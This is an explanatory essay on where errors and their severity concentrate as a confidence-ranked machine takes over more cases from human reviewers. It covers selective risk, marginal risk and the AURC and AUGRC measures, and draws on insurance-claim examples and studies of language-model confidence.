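# Where errors concentrate as automation approaches full coverage

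## Partial automation, deferral and severity

In partial automation, a machine decides some cases and people decide the others. The machine usually starts with the cases it handles most reliably, and the organisation hands over more as it comes to trust the results. A common worry is that the cases handed over last account for more than their share of the errors, and of the worst errors.

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, and a machine can decide whether to pay each one. If the machine decided all of them, it would get 500 wrong, an error rate of 5%. But the insurer can choose its coverage, which is the share of cases the machine decides without a person.

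| Coverage | Claims the machine decides | Claims left to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 95% | 9,500 | 500 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 |

Moving from 80% to 95% cuts the staff's load by three quarters. The step from 95% to 100% saves them only 500 more claims, but after it nobody looks at any claim before the decision goes out. (The 500 claims left to people at 95% coverage are not the 500 that the machine would get wrong. The numbers agree by accident, and how far the two groups overlap depends on how well the machine ranks its own answers.)

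Real insurers are well short of the top row. Lemonade, an American company that takes most of its claims through a chatbot, said in its annual report for 2025 that it had automated roughly 55% of claims by the end of that year. The chatbot refers claims to a person if they raise concerns or if it has no authority to settle them. So even a claim with clear evidence can go to a person because company policy doesn't let the chatbot settle it.

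A confidence score is a number a machine uses to rank its answers from most to least likely to be right. The insurer picks a threshold, and claims that score at or above it are processed automatically while the rest go to a person. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that such a score puts all the cases in one order, so lowering the threshold only adds cases with lower scores. The lowest-scoring cases are therefore the last to be automated. Passing a case to a person or another system is called deferral, and the cases left to people at a given coverage are called the remainder.

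People also make mistakes on the cases the machine passes to them. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the overall reliability as *c·a* + (1 − *c*)·*a*ₕ, where *c* is coverage, *a* is the machine's success rate on the cases it keeps and *a*ₕ is the success rate of human review on the others. If the insurer's staff misjudge 5% of the 2,000 claims they get at 80% coverage, they add 100 errors. Because *a* is measured on just the cases the machine keeps, the machine's overall error rate only partly determines how much human review is needed. Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% with human help, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%, because the second system's stated confidence better separated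 its failures from its successes.

Severity is the harm an error does, measured separately from its likelihood. Overpaying for a lost phone and refusing a valid claim for a burned house are each one error out of 500. Chatrath and colleagues' main measure counts them equally, with an optional limit on severe failures for work where the consequences of failure differ materially.

### The reject option

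Engineers first worked out the theory of deferral for machines that read print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied characters damaged by worn printing or noise in the device, and let the machine reject a character instead of naming it. The machine could aim to minimise expected loss, using weights fixed in advance for the consequences of its decisions, or to minimise the error rate for a given rejection rate. The theory therefore included severity from the start, though only the first goal accounts for it. Chow (1970) later gave a general relation between the rejection and error rates.

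*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Chow's rule in which the machine rejects a case when the probability of its most likely answer falls below a threshold. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1 and a human review costs λ. A decision with probability *p* of being right costs 1 − *p* on average, so review is cheaper whenever *p* is below 1 − λ. If a wrong claim decision costs ten times as much as a review, λ is 0.1 and the insurer should defer every claim on which the machine has less than a 90% chance of being right.

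A single threshold works here only because all errors are equally serious. When some errors are more serious than others, a decision about a house fire may merit review even if it is 97% likely to be right, while a much less certain decision about a stolen umbrella may not.

The rule also needs true probabilities, and Chow assumed that the designer fully knew the underlying distributions. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked what a designer can guarantee from a limited set of training examples. They named the subject "selective classification" and defined its two main quantities, coverage and risk. Risk is the average loss on the cases the machine accepts, which equals the error rate among those cases if a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0.

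El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied a classifier that must never give a wrong answer but may reject cases. It keeps every candidate rule that fits all the training examples, and answers a new case only when all of those rules agree. With a finite number of candidate rules, the share of cases it must reject shrinks as examples accumulate. With infinitely many, as when the rules are all the straight lines that could divide two classes, they showed that some distributions of cases force it to reject everything. These results assume there is no noise, so that the right answer always follows from the input, which is often not true of disputed insurance claims.

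### Three meanings of "dangerous"

A warning that the last cases are the dangerous ones may mean any of three things, and each requires different evidence.

They may mean that the machine is wrong more often on the last cases. This is more or less what a confidence score is designed to produce, since it would be useless if it didn't rank doubtful answers near the bottom. The insurer can check by having experienced staff decide a sample of claims from each part of the ranking afresh, then counting the disagreements in which the machine was wrong.

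They may mean that errors on the last cases do more harm. A low confidence score doesn't imply this, because the score ranks answers by their chance of being right and doesn't directly measure how much money is at stake or how badly the claimant needs it. If the last claims were wrong four times as often as the others but each error did a quarter of the harm, the expected harm per claim would be the same. To find out whether these errors do more harm, the insurer needs records of the harm its errors do, which are much harder to collect than a count of errors.

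Or they may mean that the last cases are of kinds nobody has tested, which leaves open whether the machine does badly on them. Frequent error is easy to confuse with lack of testing, but error-prone cases can be well tested. For example, an insurer may have decided thousands of water-damage claims in which a burst pipe is covered and a slow leak is not, and may know quite precisely how often its machine confuses the two. The first claim for damage from a new kind of home battery, by contrast, may be easy or hard, and the insurer has no record to tell which.

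Untested cases may also be automated early. A claim unlike anything in the training data can still receive a high confidence score if it matches an ordinary claim in the few features that drive the score. If the system then gets the claim wrong, a person who checks only the cases left unautomated will never see the error.

### Why the last cases differ from the rest

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), divides the reasons for rejecting a case into ambiguity and novelty. In an ambiguous case, the machine cannot recover the right answer from the features it has, even though it may have seen many similar cases. Sometimes the classes overlap, so that two claims with identical files deserve different decisions. Sometimes the model is too simple for the pattern, like a straight line fitted to a curved boundary. More training data of the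 same sort helps with neither. A novel case lies far from the training examples. The training data may never have contained that combination of circumstances, a sensor may have broken, the world may have changed since, or someone may have built the case to mislead the machine, as in insurance fraud.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases from unfamiliar ones using conformal prediction, which tests each possible answer in turn. For an insurance claim, the method measures how strange the file would look with the label "pay", compared with past claims, and then does the same with "refuse". It keeps a label if a large enough share of past claims, say more than 5%, look at least as strange. When exactly one label remains, the machine answers. The claim is ambiguous if both remain, and unlike anything the insurer has settled before if neither does. The method's guarantees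 on the error rate of its answers assume that new cases are drawn from the same mix as the old ones, and a new kind of claim breaks that assumption.

Missing information deserves separate treatment because the remedy is different. Hendrickx and colleagues classify it as a source of ambiguity, since the feature that would decide the matter is not in the file. Research on language models divides the problem further. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a test, *AbstentionBench* (2025), with six reasons why a question has no proper answer as posed, including a missing premise, a false premise, wording that allows several readings and facts that have changed since training. All of these turn up in claims offices, for example when a claimant leaves out the date of the loss or assumes that a lapsed policy is still running. *AbstentionBench* counts a request for clarification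 as a proper response to an underspecified question, and that seems right for claims as well. A clerk who can telephone the claimant will probably do better than the machine, but one who has only the same incomplete file may not.

### Hard for the machine, hard for a person

Deferral helps when the person does better than the machine on the deferred cases, and a low confidence score does not establish that. The best evidence on how far people and machines find the same cases difficult comes from examinations and puzzles. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave more than 20 language models questions whose difficulty for students was known from field tests. On 667 items from the United States medical licensing examination, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models was only 0.13, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no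 relation. It reached 0.39 on school mathematics. Among the third of medical items that were hardest for people, 70.4% were each solved by over 90% of the models, compared with 75.6% of all the medical items, so knowing that students struggled with an item gave very little indication of whether the models would.

The reverse pattern, items that people find easy and most models fail, was rare in that study, at 0% to 1.3% of items depending on the exam. This gives an insurer little reassurance, because the measure counts only items that more than half of the models got wrong. It therefore misses weaknesses peculiar to one model, and an insurer may well run just one. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an example of the reverse pattern in word puzzles, where about 83% of people found the word "loll" and the models missed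 it 98% of the time.

Even with newer models, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are related but not the same. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, model accuracy generally rose with the number of people who got an item right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments had missed, and the researchers found no single cause when they inspected those items. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), the accuracy of five volunteers on French trivia fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while models stayed close to random guessing at every level on topics where they were weak. If claims behave at all like this, some of those left after automation will be routine for any clerk, and some will be as hard for the clerk as for the machine.

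Dividing cases between people and an algorithm can still produce fewer errors than either would make alone. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) studied retinal photographs used to detect diabetic eye disease. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the images and the algorithm on about 4%. Giving some images to the algorithm and the others to doctors lowered the rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, but its error rate on a small group was far above its average. Part of the gain came from having several doctors look at each difficult image. They had time to do this because they had fewer images to read, so an office that automates to cut staff would not get that part of the gain.

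The difficulty of a case also does not determine how much harm a mistake causes. A smudged receipt for a $40 umbrella is hard to read, but misjudging it does little harm. A machine might refuse a well-documented claim for a burned house because someone entered the wrong policy date. A clerk with the paper file would find that claim easy to decide, yet the refusal could ruin the family that made it.

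## How errors spread along the confidence ranking

Suppose the insurer's most experienced staff decide all 10,000 claims from scratch to find which 500 the machine got wrong. The insurer then sorts the claims by confidence score, highest first, and counts the errors in each of three bands. The figures are invented.

| Claims, most confident first | Errors | Error rate in the band | Coverage so far | Error rate so far |
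| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 8,000 | 80 | 1% | 80% | 1.0% |
| Next 1,500 | 180 | 12% | 95% | 2.7% |
| Last 500 | 240 | 48% | 100% | 5.0% |

The right-hand column is El-Yaniv and Wiener's measure of risk, usually called selective risk. Write it as *R*(*c*), where *c* is coverage. The risk-coverage curve is the plot of *R*(*c*) against *c* as the insurer lowers the threshold. On that curve the step from 95% to 100% looks modest, a rise from 2.7% to 5.0%. But the machine gets 48% of the claims added in that step wrong, and they account for 48% of all its errors. (The two percentages agree only because the band happens to hold 500 claims and the machine happens to make 500 errors.)

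### Average risk and marginal risk

Marginal risk is the error rate among the cases added by a small increase in coverage. It follows from the curve in two steps. First multiply selective risk by coverage. The product *c*·*R*(*c*) is the number of errors so far as a share of all claims, including those the machine hasn't touched. At 95% coverage it is 2.6%, or 260 claims in 10,000. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call this product the generalized risk. Then ask how fast it grows. Raising coverage from *c* to *c* + *h* adds a share *h* of new claims, and the errors among them come to (*c* + *h*)·*R*(*c* + *h*) − *c*·*R*(*c*). Dividing by *h* and letting *h* shrink gives the marginal risk *m*(*c*):

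*m*(*c*) = d/d*c* [*c*·*R*(*c*)] = *R*(*c*) + *c*·*R*′(*c*)

Rearranging gives *R*′(*c*) = (*m*(*c*) − *R*(*c*)) / *c*. The curve rises only where the newly added cases have a higher error rate than the average for those already covered.

The same algebra explains why an average can hide a very bad last slice. When a slice of width *w* brings coverage up to *c*, selective risk changes by *w*/*c* times the difference between the slice's error rate and the earlier average. For the last 500 claims, that is 0.05 × (48 − 2.7), or about 2.3 percentage points. Even if the machine had got all of the last 100 claims wrong, they would have raised the average by less than one point. A manager who sees only a monthly error rate could easily attribute a change that small to chance.

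A customer who knows only that the machine decided her claim should look at selective risk. An insurer considering whether to automate the last 500 claims should compare the marginal risk with its own staff's error rate on those claims. Chow's rule is in effect a rule about marginal risk too. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the insurer should stop automating where marginal risk reaches 10%, which in this example happens before the end of the middle band.

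Marginal risk is also easiest to measure where it is high, because a sample of 100 claims would contain about 48 errors if drawn from the last band and about one if drawn from the first.

### The best possible ranking

Let *a* be the machine's accuracy at full coverage, here 0.95. A perfect ranking would put all 9,500 right answers ahead of all 500 wrong ones. The machine would answer only claims it gets right until coverage reached *a*, so its accuracy would be 100% up to that point. After that, it would get every added claim wrong. At a coverage *c* above *a*, right answers would still be a share *a* of all claims, so accuracy would be *a*/*c*, which is 97.9% at 97% coverage and 95% at 100%.

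Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a real machine falls below this perfect-ordering bound at each coverage level. In the claims example, the gap is 1.0 point at 80% coverage and 2.7 points at 95%. At 100% it is zero, because every answer is included and the ranking no longer affects the error rate.

Under the perfect ranking, marginal risk is zero up to 95% coverage and 100% afterwards, so the machine gets all of the last 500 claims wrong. A random ranking would leave only about 25 errors among them. A better confidence score therefore makes the last band look worse, because it moves more of the errors there. A good ranking benefits only an insurer that stops short of full coverage, since one that automates every claim makes 500 errors whatever the order.

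### Why real rankings fall short

Rabanser and Papernot show that the gap at any coverage is at most the sum of five terms. One is noise in the cases. Suppose 100 claims have identical files and 60 of them deserve payment. The best the machine can do is pay all 100 and get 40 wrong, and no score computed from the file can separate those 40 from the other 60. No machine can therefore reach the perfect-ordering bound when the files don't determine the right decision.

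Approximation error comes from a model too simple to match even the best rule the files allow. Ranking error is the loss from putting claims in the wrong order. To define it, take the share *c* of claims on which the machine really is likeliest to be right, and find its average chance of being right there. Then subtract the same average for the claims that the confidence score actually selects. Statistical noise arises because the insurer measures the curve on a limited number of claims, *n*, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. A residual term collects practical faults, chiefly training that stopped before finding the best fit and a change in the mix of cases since training. (Situations absent from the training data altogether are an extreme form of such a change.)

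The sum is an upper limit, and it doesn't assign each error to one cause. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact, since a larger model often improves both the answers and their order. But their image experiments support several of the terms separately. More expressive networks came closer to the bound on two photo datasets. The curve dropped when they tested on the images whose labels people disagreed about most, and the gap widened as they corrupted the images more severely.

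### Rescaling the score without reordering the cases

People often respond to an unreliable confidence score by calibrating it, which means adjusting the scores so that, for example, 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are right. Suppose three claims score 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, and calibration lowers those scores to 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60. The claims stay in the same order, so at any given coverage the machine answers the same claims and makes the same errors, and the risk-coverage curve doesn't move. Calibration is still useful for a rule like Chow's, which needs scores that can serve as probabilities.

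Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, is a partial exception. It divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This can't change the order of cases when there are two possible answers, such as "pay" and "refuse", but it can when there are three or more. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, dividing by three changes two cases' probabilities from 0.576 and 0.512 to 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses their order. Such swaps require finely matched outputs and are rare. On a test with 100 image classes, temperature scaling made the probabilities much more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders cases, reduced the gap most.

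A machine's confidence scores can be well calibrated without ranking its answers well, and vice versa. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, argue that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction, which means answering only the cases whose confidence scores pass a threshold. For example, a machine that is right on 95% of claims and scores every claim 0.95 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to tell which claims are doubtful. If a machine instead scores all its right answers 0.02 and all its wrong ones 0.01, it ranks them perfectly despite being very badly calibrated.

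Changing the confidence score can reduce error at a given coverage without changing any answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested this on science questions with Qwen-7B, a small language model. Ranking answers by the model's check of its own answers, instead of by a score based on the probability it assigned to them, cut error at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. It also raised the coverage available at a 10% error rate from under 1% to 46%. The gain was smaller on questions that test truthfulness, where error at 80% coverage fell from 44.4% to 39.5%, and another probability-based score did better, at 37.5%.

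### Measured rankings

The invented bands resemble a real case. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a standard image classifier on 45,000 small photographs in ten classes and tested it on 10,000 others, of which it got 708 wrong. The confidence score was the probability that the network gave to its chosen class. Counting errors band by band gives this:

| Images, most confident first | Errors | Error rate in the band | Selective risk so far |
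| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 5,000 | 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Next 2,000 | 35 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Next 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Next 1,000 | 185 | 18.5% | 3.1% |
| Last 1,000 | 425 | 42.5% | 7.1% |

The lowest-confidence tenth of the images contains 60% of the errors. People who took over that tenth would have to go through 575 right answers to find 425 wrong ones. The other 283 errors are among the images that the network would keep at 90% coverage. These results come from one training run on one collection of clean images, so they are best read as an example of a ranking that works under easy conditions.

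Results for language models are much more mixed. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on 524 items covering areas such as learning, attention and social reasoning. Each model said whether it would keep or withdraw each answer and whether it would bet on it, and these two choices gave a confidence score with four levels. Cacioli summarised each model's confidence ranking by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outranks a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

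| Model | Accuracy at 100% coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7% | 97.7% | 0.717 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.4% | 97.0% | 0.646 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 94.3% | 0.522 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 92.6% | 96.2% | 0.518 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.3% | 71.0% | 0.031 |

The confidence rankings of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separate right answers from wrong ones, though not very sharply. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranking is flat. It kept 96.6% of its answers, and 94.3% of those were right, compared with 94.4% of the ones it withdrew. Qwen 80B Think withdrew only five of 524 answers. With an AUROC so close to 0.5, its apparent gain at 50% coverage probably depends on how the many tied answers were sorted. An insurer with scores like these could not identify the 5% of claims with the lowest confidence, because nearly every claim would have the same confidence level as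 most of the others.

DeepSeek-R1's confidence ranking was reversed, with the lowest-ranked answers the most likely to be right. It kept 18.1% of its answers, and only a quarter of those were right, compared with 98.6% of the answers it withdrew. At 10% coverage, its accuracy was 11.3%. Roughly nine tenths of its errors were in the top fifth of the ranking, which an operator would automate first.

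Reversing R1's scores would give an AUROC of 0.969, better than any other model in the study, but this would not be a dependable fix. Cacioli reports R1's AUROC separately for two of the six areas. In one, the ranking was completely inverted, and in the other it was no better than chance. Even the 14 models that passed Cacioli's checks averaged only 0.624, and each had at least one area below 0.55. The coarse scale probably accounts for some of this, since among those 14 the models that kept the most answers tended to have the lowest AUROC. The study also used only one set of items and one way of asking for confidence. Still, the results are reason enough to check, for each model and each kind of work, whether the last cases hold most of the errors.

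### Confident errors

A confident error is a wrong answer with a high confidence score, so it is automated early. The claims example has 80 of them in its first band. They are ranking failures because each one ranks above correct answers that should come before it, and a stricter threshold may not remove them.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) show how this happens with a popular score called semantic entropy in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. The method samples several replies to the same question from a language model, groups them by meaning, and treats a wide spread of meanings as a sign of doubt. But a model that gives the same wrong reply every time shows no spread. When they tested a small Qwen model on trivia, a large group of answers, some right and some wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero, so no threshold on the score could separate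 the right ones from the wrong ones.

Phillips and colleagues found that a small Mistral model relying on entropy scores could not get its error rate on biomedical questions down to 15% at any useful coverage, a limit they call a risk floor. When they set a threshold to meet a strict target on one set of questions, the error rate on new questions stayed well above the target. Adding a second signal lowered the floor. This signal came from a simple classifier, trained on questions with known answers, that used the model's internal state to estimate whether its answer would be right. The combination helped on most tests but not reliably on the hardest medical set, and the four models tested were all small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

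Larger models have the problem too, at least when they state their confidence in words or numbers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) examined GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Stated confidence was usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones, but it was often still high, and in one DeepSeek setting the average was nearly the same for both. *HACK* (2025) looked only at errors that models made even though they had the knowledge to answer correctly. Between 9% and 43% of those errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

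### What the area under the curve measures

Researchers who compare confidence scores usually want one number for the whole risk-coverage curve. The most common is the area under the curve, or AURC. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out that AURC estimates the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked uniformly at random.

An error's effect on this area depends on its position *t* in the ranking, where *t* = 0.3 means that 30% of cases have higher scores. The error counts towards *R*(*c*) at every coverage *c* from *t* to 1, averaged each time over a share *c* of the cases. Its total weight is therefore the integral of 1/*c* from *t* to 1, which is −ln *t*. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the same weight and shows that it averages 1 over all cases,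 so AURC is an error rate that gives more weight to confident errors. An error 1% of the way down the ranking has weight 4.6, one halfway down has weight 0.69, and one at the 95% mark has weight 0.05.

Traub and colleagues object that AURC puts too much weight on a few confident errors. In one of their comparisons on photographs, a method that was worse at both classifying and ranking got the better AURC, because the other method had made a handful of very confident errors. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Their alternative, AUGRC, is the area under the generalized risk *c*·*R*(*c*), in which an error at position *t* has weight 1 − *t*, which declines steadily down the ranking. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

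Neither area says much about the last cases. The table applies both to the claims example, assuming that errors spread evenly within each band.

| Claims, most confident first | Share of errors | Share of AURC | Share of AUGRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 8,000 | 16% | 76% | 63% |
| Next 1,500 | 36% | 19% | 29% |
| Last 500 | 48% | 5% | 8% |

If the machine got 340 of the last 500 claims wrong instead of 240, AURC would rise only from 0.0128 to 0.0131. Two more errors among the first 8,000 would raise it about as much.

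This weighting is sensible for some purposes. Luo and colleagues train language models with AURC as the goal, and they defend its emphasis on confident answers by arguing that these are likely to be kept whatever threshold the user picks. That is a good reason if the user might have the model answer only a small share of cases, but a poor one for an insurer that already automates 95% of cases and is considering 100%.

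Excess AURC is meant to measure the quality of the ranking separately from the accuracy of the answers. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) defines it as AURC minus the area that a perfect ranking of the same answers would have. That minimum area is approximately *r* + (1 − *r*)·ln(1 − *r*), where *r* is the overall error rate. For the insurer, the minimum is 0.0013 and the excess is 0.0115, which is also the total area of Rabanser and Papernot's gap. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that the excess is still highly sensitive to the overall error rate, and proposes dividing it by the excess of a random ranking, so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The insurer's ranking scores about 0.24.

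When two confidence scores rank the same set of answers, accuracy is the same for both, and AUGRC always puts the scores in the same order as AUROC does. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) confirms this on its own data. AUGRC therefore adds no evidence beyond AUROC about which score is better. In one of that paper's tests, one score did better on the whole-curve measure while the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at a 10% operating point, though the data were too few to settle either comparison.

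Gogulapati's experiment shows more clearly how AURC can hide what happens near full coverage. Adding a second signal to the confidence score, based on how far an image lay from typical members of its predicted class, raised AURC by 58%. Nearly all of the increase came from the confident end, where errors among the 5,000 highest-ranked images rose from 8 to 34. At 90% coverage the two scores let through 283 and 286 errors, which left almost the same number in the last tenth, so the difference in AURC would not have helped someone about to automate that tenth.

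Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area for only part of the curve when some coverages are irrelevant to an application. For a decision about the last 5%, a count of errors in that band is simpler and easier to explain. A risk-coverage curve drawn from counts of right and wrong answers, even a complete one, leaves out the severity of errors. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with identical curves can differ in how severe their errors are.

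## Whether the least confident cases carry the worst errors

The expected harm of letting a machine decide a claim is the chance that it decides wrongly multiplied by the harm a wrong decision would do. A good confidence score ranks claims only by the chance of error. As confidence falls, the severity of errors may rise, stay level or fall. The share of total harm that comes from the least confident claims, which are automated last, depends on the direction and steepness of that trend.

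Let *m*(*t*) be the error rate at position *t* in the ranking, and let *s*(*t*) be the average severity of the errors there. Harm-weighted risk is selective risk in which each error counts in proportion to its severity:

*H*(*c*) = (1/*c*) · ∫₀ᶜ *m*(*t*)·*s*(*t*) d*t*

If every error has severity 1, *H*(*c*) equals the selective risk *R*(*c*). A claim added at coverage *c* has an expected harm of *m*(*c*)·*s*(*c*), so this harm grows with coverage unless severity falls faster than the error rate rises.

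The insurer must average severity over the errors in each band, not over all the claims in it. If the machine tends to fail on the larger claims in a band, the average claim size understates the average cost of an error.

### Three cost patterns

The table multiplies the 80, 180 and 240 errors in the three bands of the claims example by three invented sets of costs.

| Cost of an error in the first, middle and last band | Harm from the first 8,000 claims | Harm from the next 1,500 | Harm from the last 500 |
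| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100, $300, $1,000 | 3% | 18% | 79% |
| $300, $300, $300 | 16% | 36% | 48% |
| $2,000, $300, $100 | 67% | 23% | 10% |

The ordinary risk-coverage curve is the same in all three rows, but the harm-weighted curves differ. With rising costs, the average harm per automated claim increases from $1.00 at 80% coverage to $6.53 at 95% and $30.20 at 100%. With falling costs, it increases only from $20.00 to $22.53 and $23.80 at the same coverage levels.

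Errors cost more as the system's confidence falls when high-stakes cases are also complex. An insurance claim for a factory fire is expensive to misjudge, and the system's confidence is low because the file contains several policies, a disputed cause and conflicting valuations. A claim for a lost umbrella involves little money and only one receipt, so the system's confidence is higher.

The average cost of an error stays level across the confidence ranking when a case's stakes are unrelated to its difficulty. A blurred scan or a name spelled in two ways, for example, lowers confidence in a $50 claim as much as in a $50,000 one. Individual errors may still vary enormously in cost. The total harm in the $300 row is $150,000, so one more $150,000 error anywhere in the ranking would double it.

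*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about building regulations, and the stakes of a question were nearly unrelated to error. The paper gave life-safety items a weight of 3, compliance items 2 and general items 1. Over 97 runs, this weighting raised the error rate by half a percentage point on average, and the difference was within the margin of uncertainty in 87 of the 95 runs with full records.

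Errors in the machine's most confident decisions do more harm than errors in its doubtful ones when nobody checks the confident decisions before they take effect. An insurer might send those out at once and hold the doubtful ones for a few days, so that a claimant can object or an auditor can look at a sample. A wrongful refusal caught during the delay can be corrected with a telephone call. The same refusal, sent out unchecked, could keep a family in temporary housing for months. The severity of an error therefore depends partly on the insurer's own routine, and would change if the insurer dropped the delay.

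An insurer can also produce falling costs by setting the machine to avoid the more expensive error. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) states the standard rule for choosing between two answers when a miss costs more than a false alarm. The machine should give the positive answer whenever its probability exceeds *C*ꜰᴘ / (*C*ꜰɴ + *C*ꜰᴘ), where *C*ꜰᴘ is the cost of a false alarm and *C*ꜰɴ the cost of a miss. Suppose refusing a valid claim costs $900 and paying an invalid one costs $100. The machine should then pay any claim with more than a 10% chance of being valid. It will make more errors than before, but those on doubtful claims will cost only $100 each. It will refuse a claim only when it is at least 90% sure the claim is invalid, so it will make every $900 error with high confidence. The rule lowers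 total harm if the probabilities are accurate, but an overconfident machine will refuse valid claims more often than the insurer planned.

### Total harm and harm per claim

Even in the row with falling costs, expected harm per claim is highest in the last band, at $48 (48% of $100), compared with $20 in the first (1% of $2,000). The first band contributes more total harm only because it has 16 times as many claims.

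The first band does as much total harm as the last if its errors are three times as harmful, since it has a third as many of them. Its errors would have to be 48 times as harmful for a single claim in the first band to carry as much expected harm as one in the last. An insurer could therefore find that most of its harm came from confident decisions, even though a reviewer with time for one more claim should still choose it from the bottom of the ranking.

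### Severity by type of question

Records of real harm are scarce, so most direct tests assign severity by a rule. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) used three sets of questions about medical images to test five models that read both images and text. It sorted the types of question into three tiers by the harm a wrong answer might do, then measured each model's harm-weighted yield. This is the largest share of the workload that a model could answer with an error rate of at most 20%, with questions weighted by potential harm in both the workload and the errors.

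With equal weights, the best confidence score on SLAKE, a set of questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images, gave a yield of 34.6%. Weights of 1, 2 and 4 lowered it to 24.6%, and weights of 1, 3 and 9 to 19.9%. On GMAI-MMBench, which covers a much wider range of clinical tasks, the steep weights raised the best yield slightly, from 10.9% to 12.4%.

The models' accuracy in each tier explains the difference.

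| Question set | Low harm | Moderate harm | High harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SLAKE | 79.3% | 59.4% | 43.3% |
| PATH-VQA | no questions | 48.5% | 33.7% |
| GMAI-MMBench | 38.1% | 44.6% | 50.4% |

On SLAKE, the potential harm from errors seems to rise as automation extends to less confident answers. High-harm questions made up 14.9% of the set but only 5.3% of the answers accepted at equal weights with the best score, so most of them were left in the remainder. On GMAI-MMBench, the models did comparatively well at diagnosing disease and grading its severity, and badly at low-harm tasks such as judging image quality. With some of the scores, an operator who automated the confident answers there would take on slightly more than a proportional share of the high-harm work.

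A language model drafted the harm tiers and the researchers reviewed them, but no clinician checked them. The tiers also treat every wrong answer to a given type of question as equally bad, although one type may include both mistaking a tumour for a cyst and mistaking one benign growth for another. Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose each threshold using the same answers they scored, so the yields are upper limits that a hospital might not reach. Comparing the two sets is still useful because the same models and weights moved the yield in opposite directions.

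### Severity by wrong answer

Grading each wrong option separately allows errors on the same question to differ in severity. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), two radiologists graded the wrong options in 169 radiology questions. Of the models' 572 wrong answers, 28% were of low severity, 42% moderate and 31% high. These percentages are compatible with any of the three severity patterns because they don't show where the severe errors fall in the confidence ranking.

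Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. They gave 200 radiology questions to 34 language models. A radiologist had marked the options that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if a doctor acted on them. The confidence score measured how consistently a model picked the same option when asked the same question repeatedly.

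When the models worked without reference material, their average confidence was 94.9% on right answers, 86.8% on wrong ones and 87.8% on the dangerous wrong ones. Confidence differed somewhat between right and wrong answers, but hardly at all between dangerous errors and other errors. Dangerous errors made up 12.0% of all answers. About two thirds of them (8.0% of all answers) had a confidence of at least 80%, so a hospital that accepted every answer at or above that threshold would have let them through.

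Higher accuracy did not reliably reduce confident dangerous errors. A system that searched a radiology reference site in several steps raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 78.1% and cut dangerous errors from 12.0% to 10.3% of answers, but confident dangerous errors stayed at 8.0%. Notes written by clinicians who knew the right answer cut dangerous errors to 2.6% and confident ones to 1.6%, but no hospital could supply such notes for a case it had not yet diagnosed.

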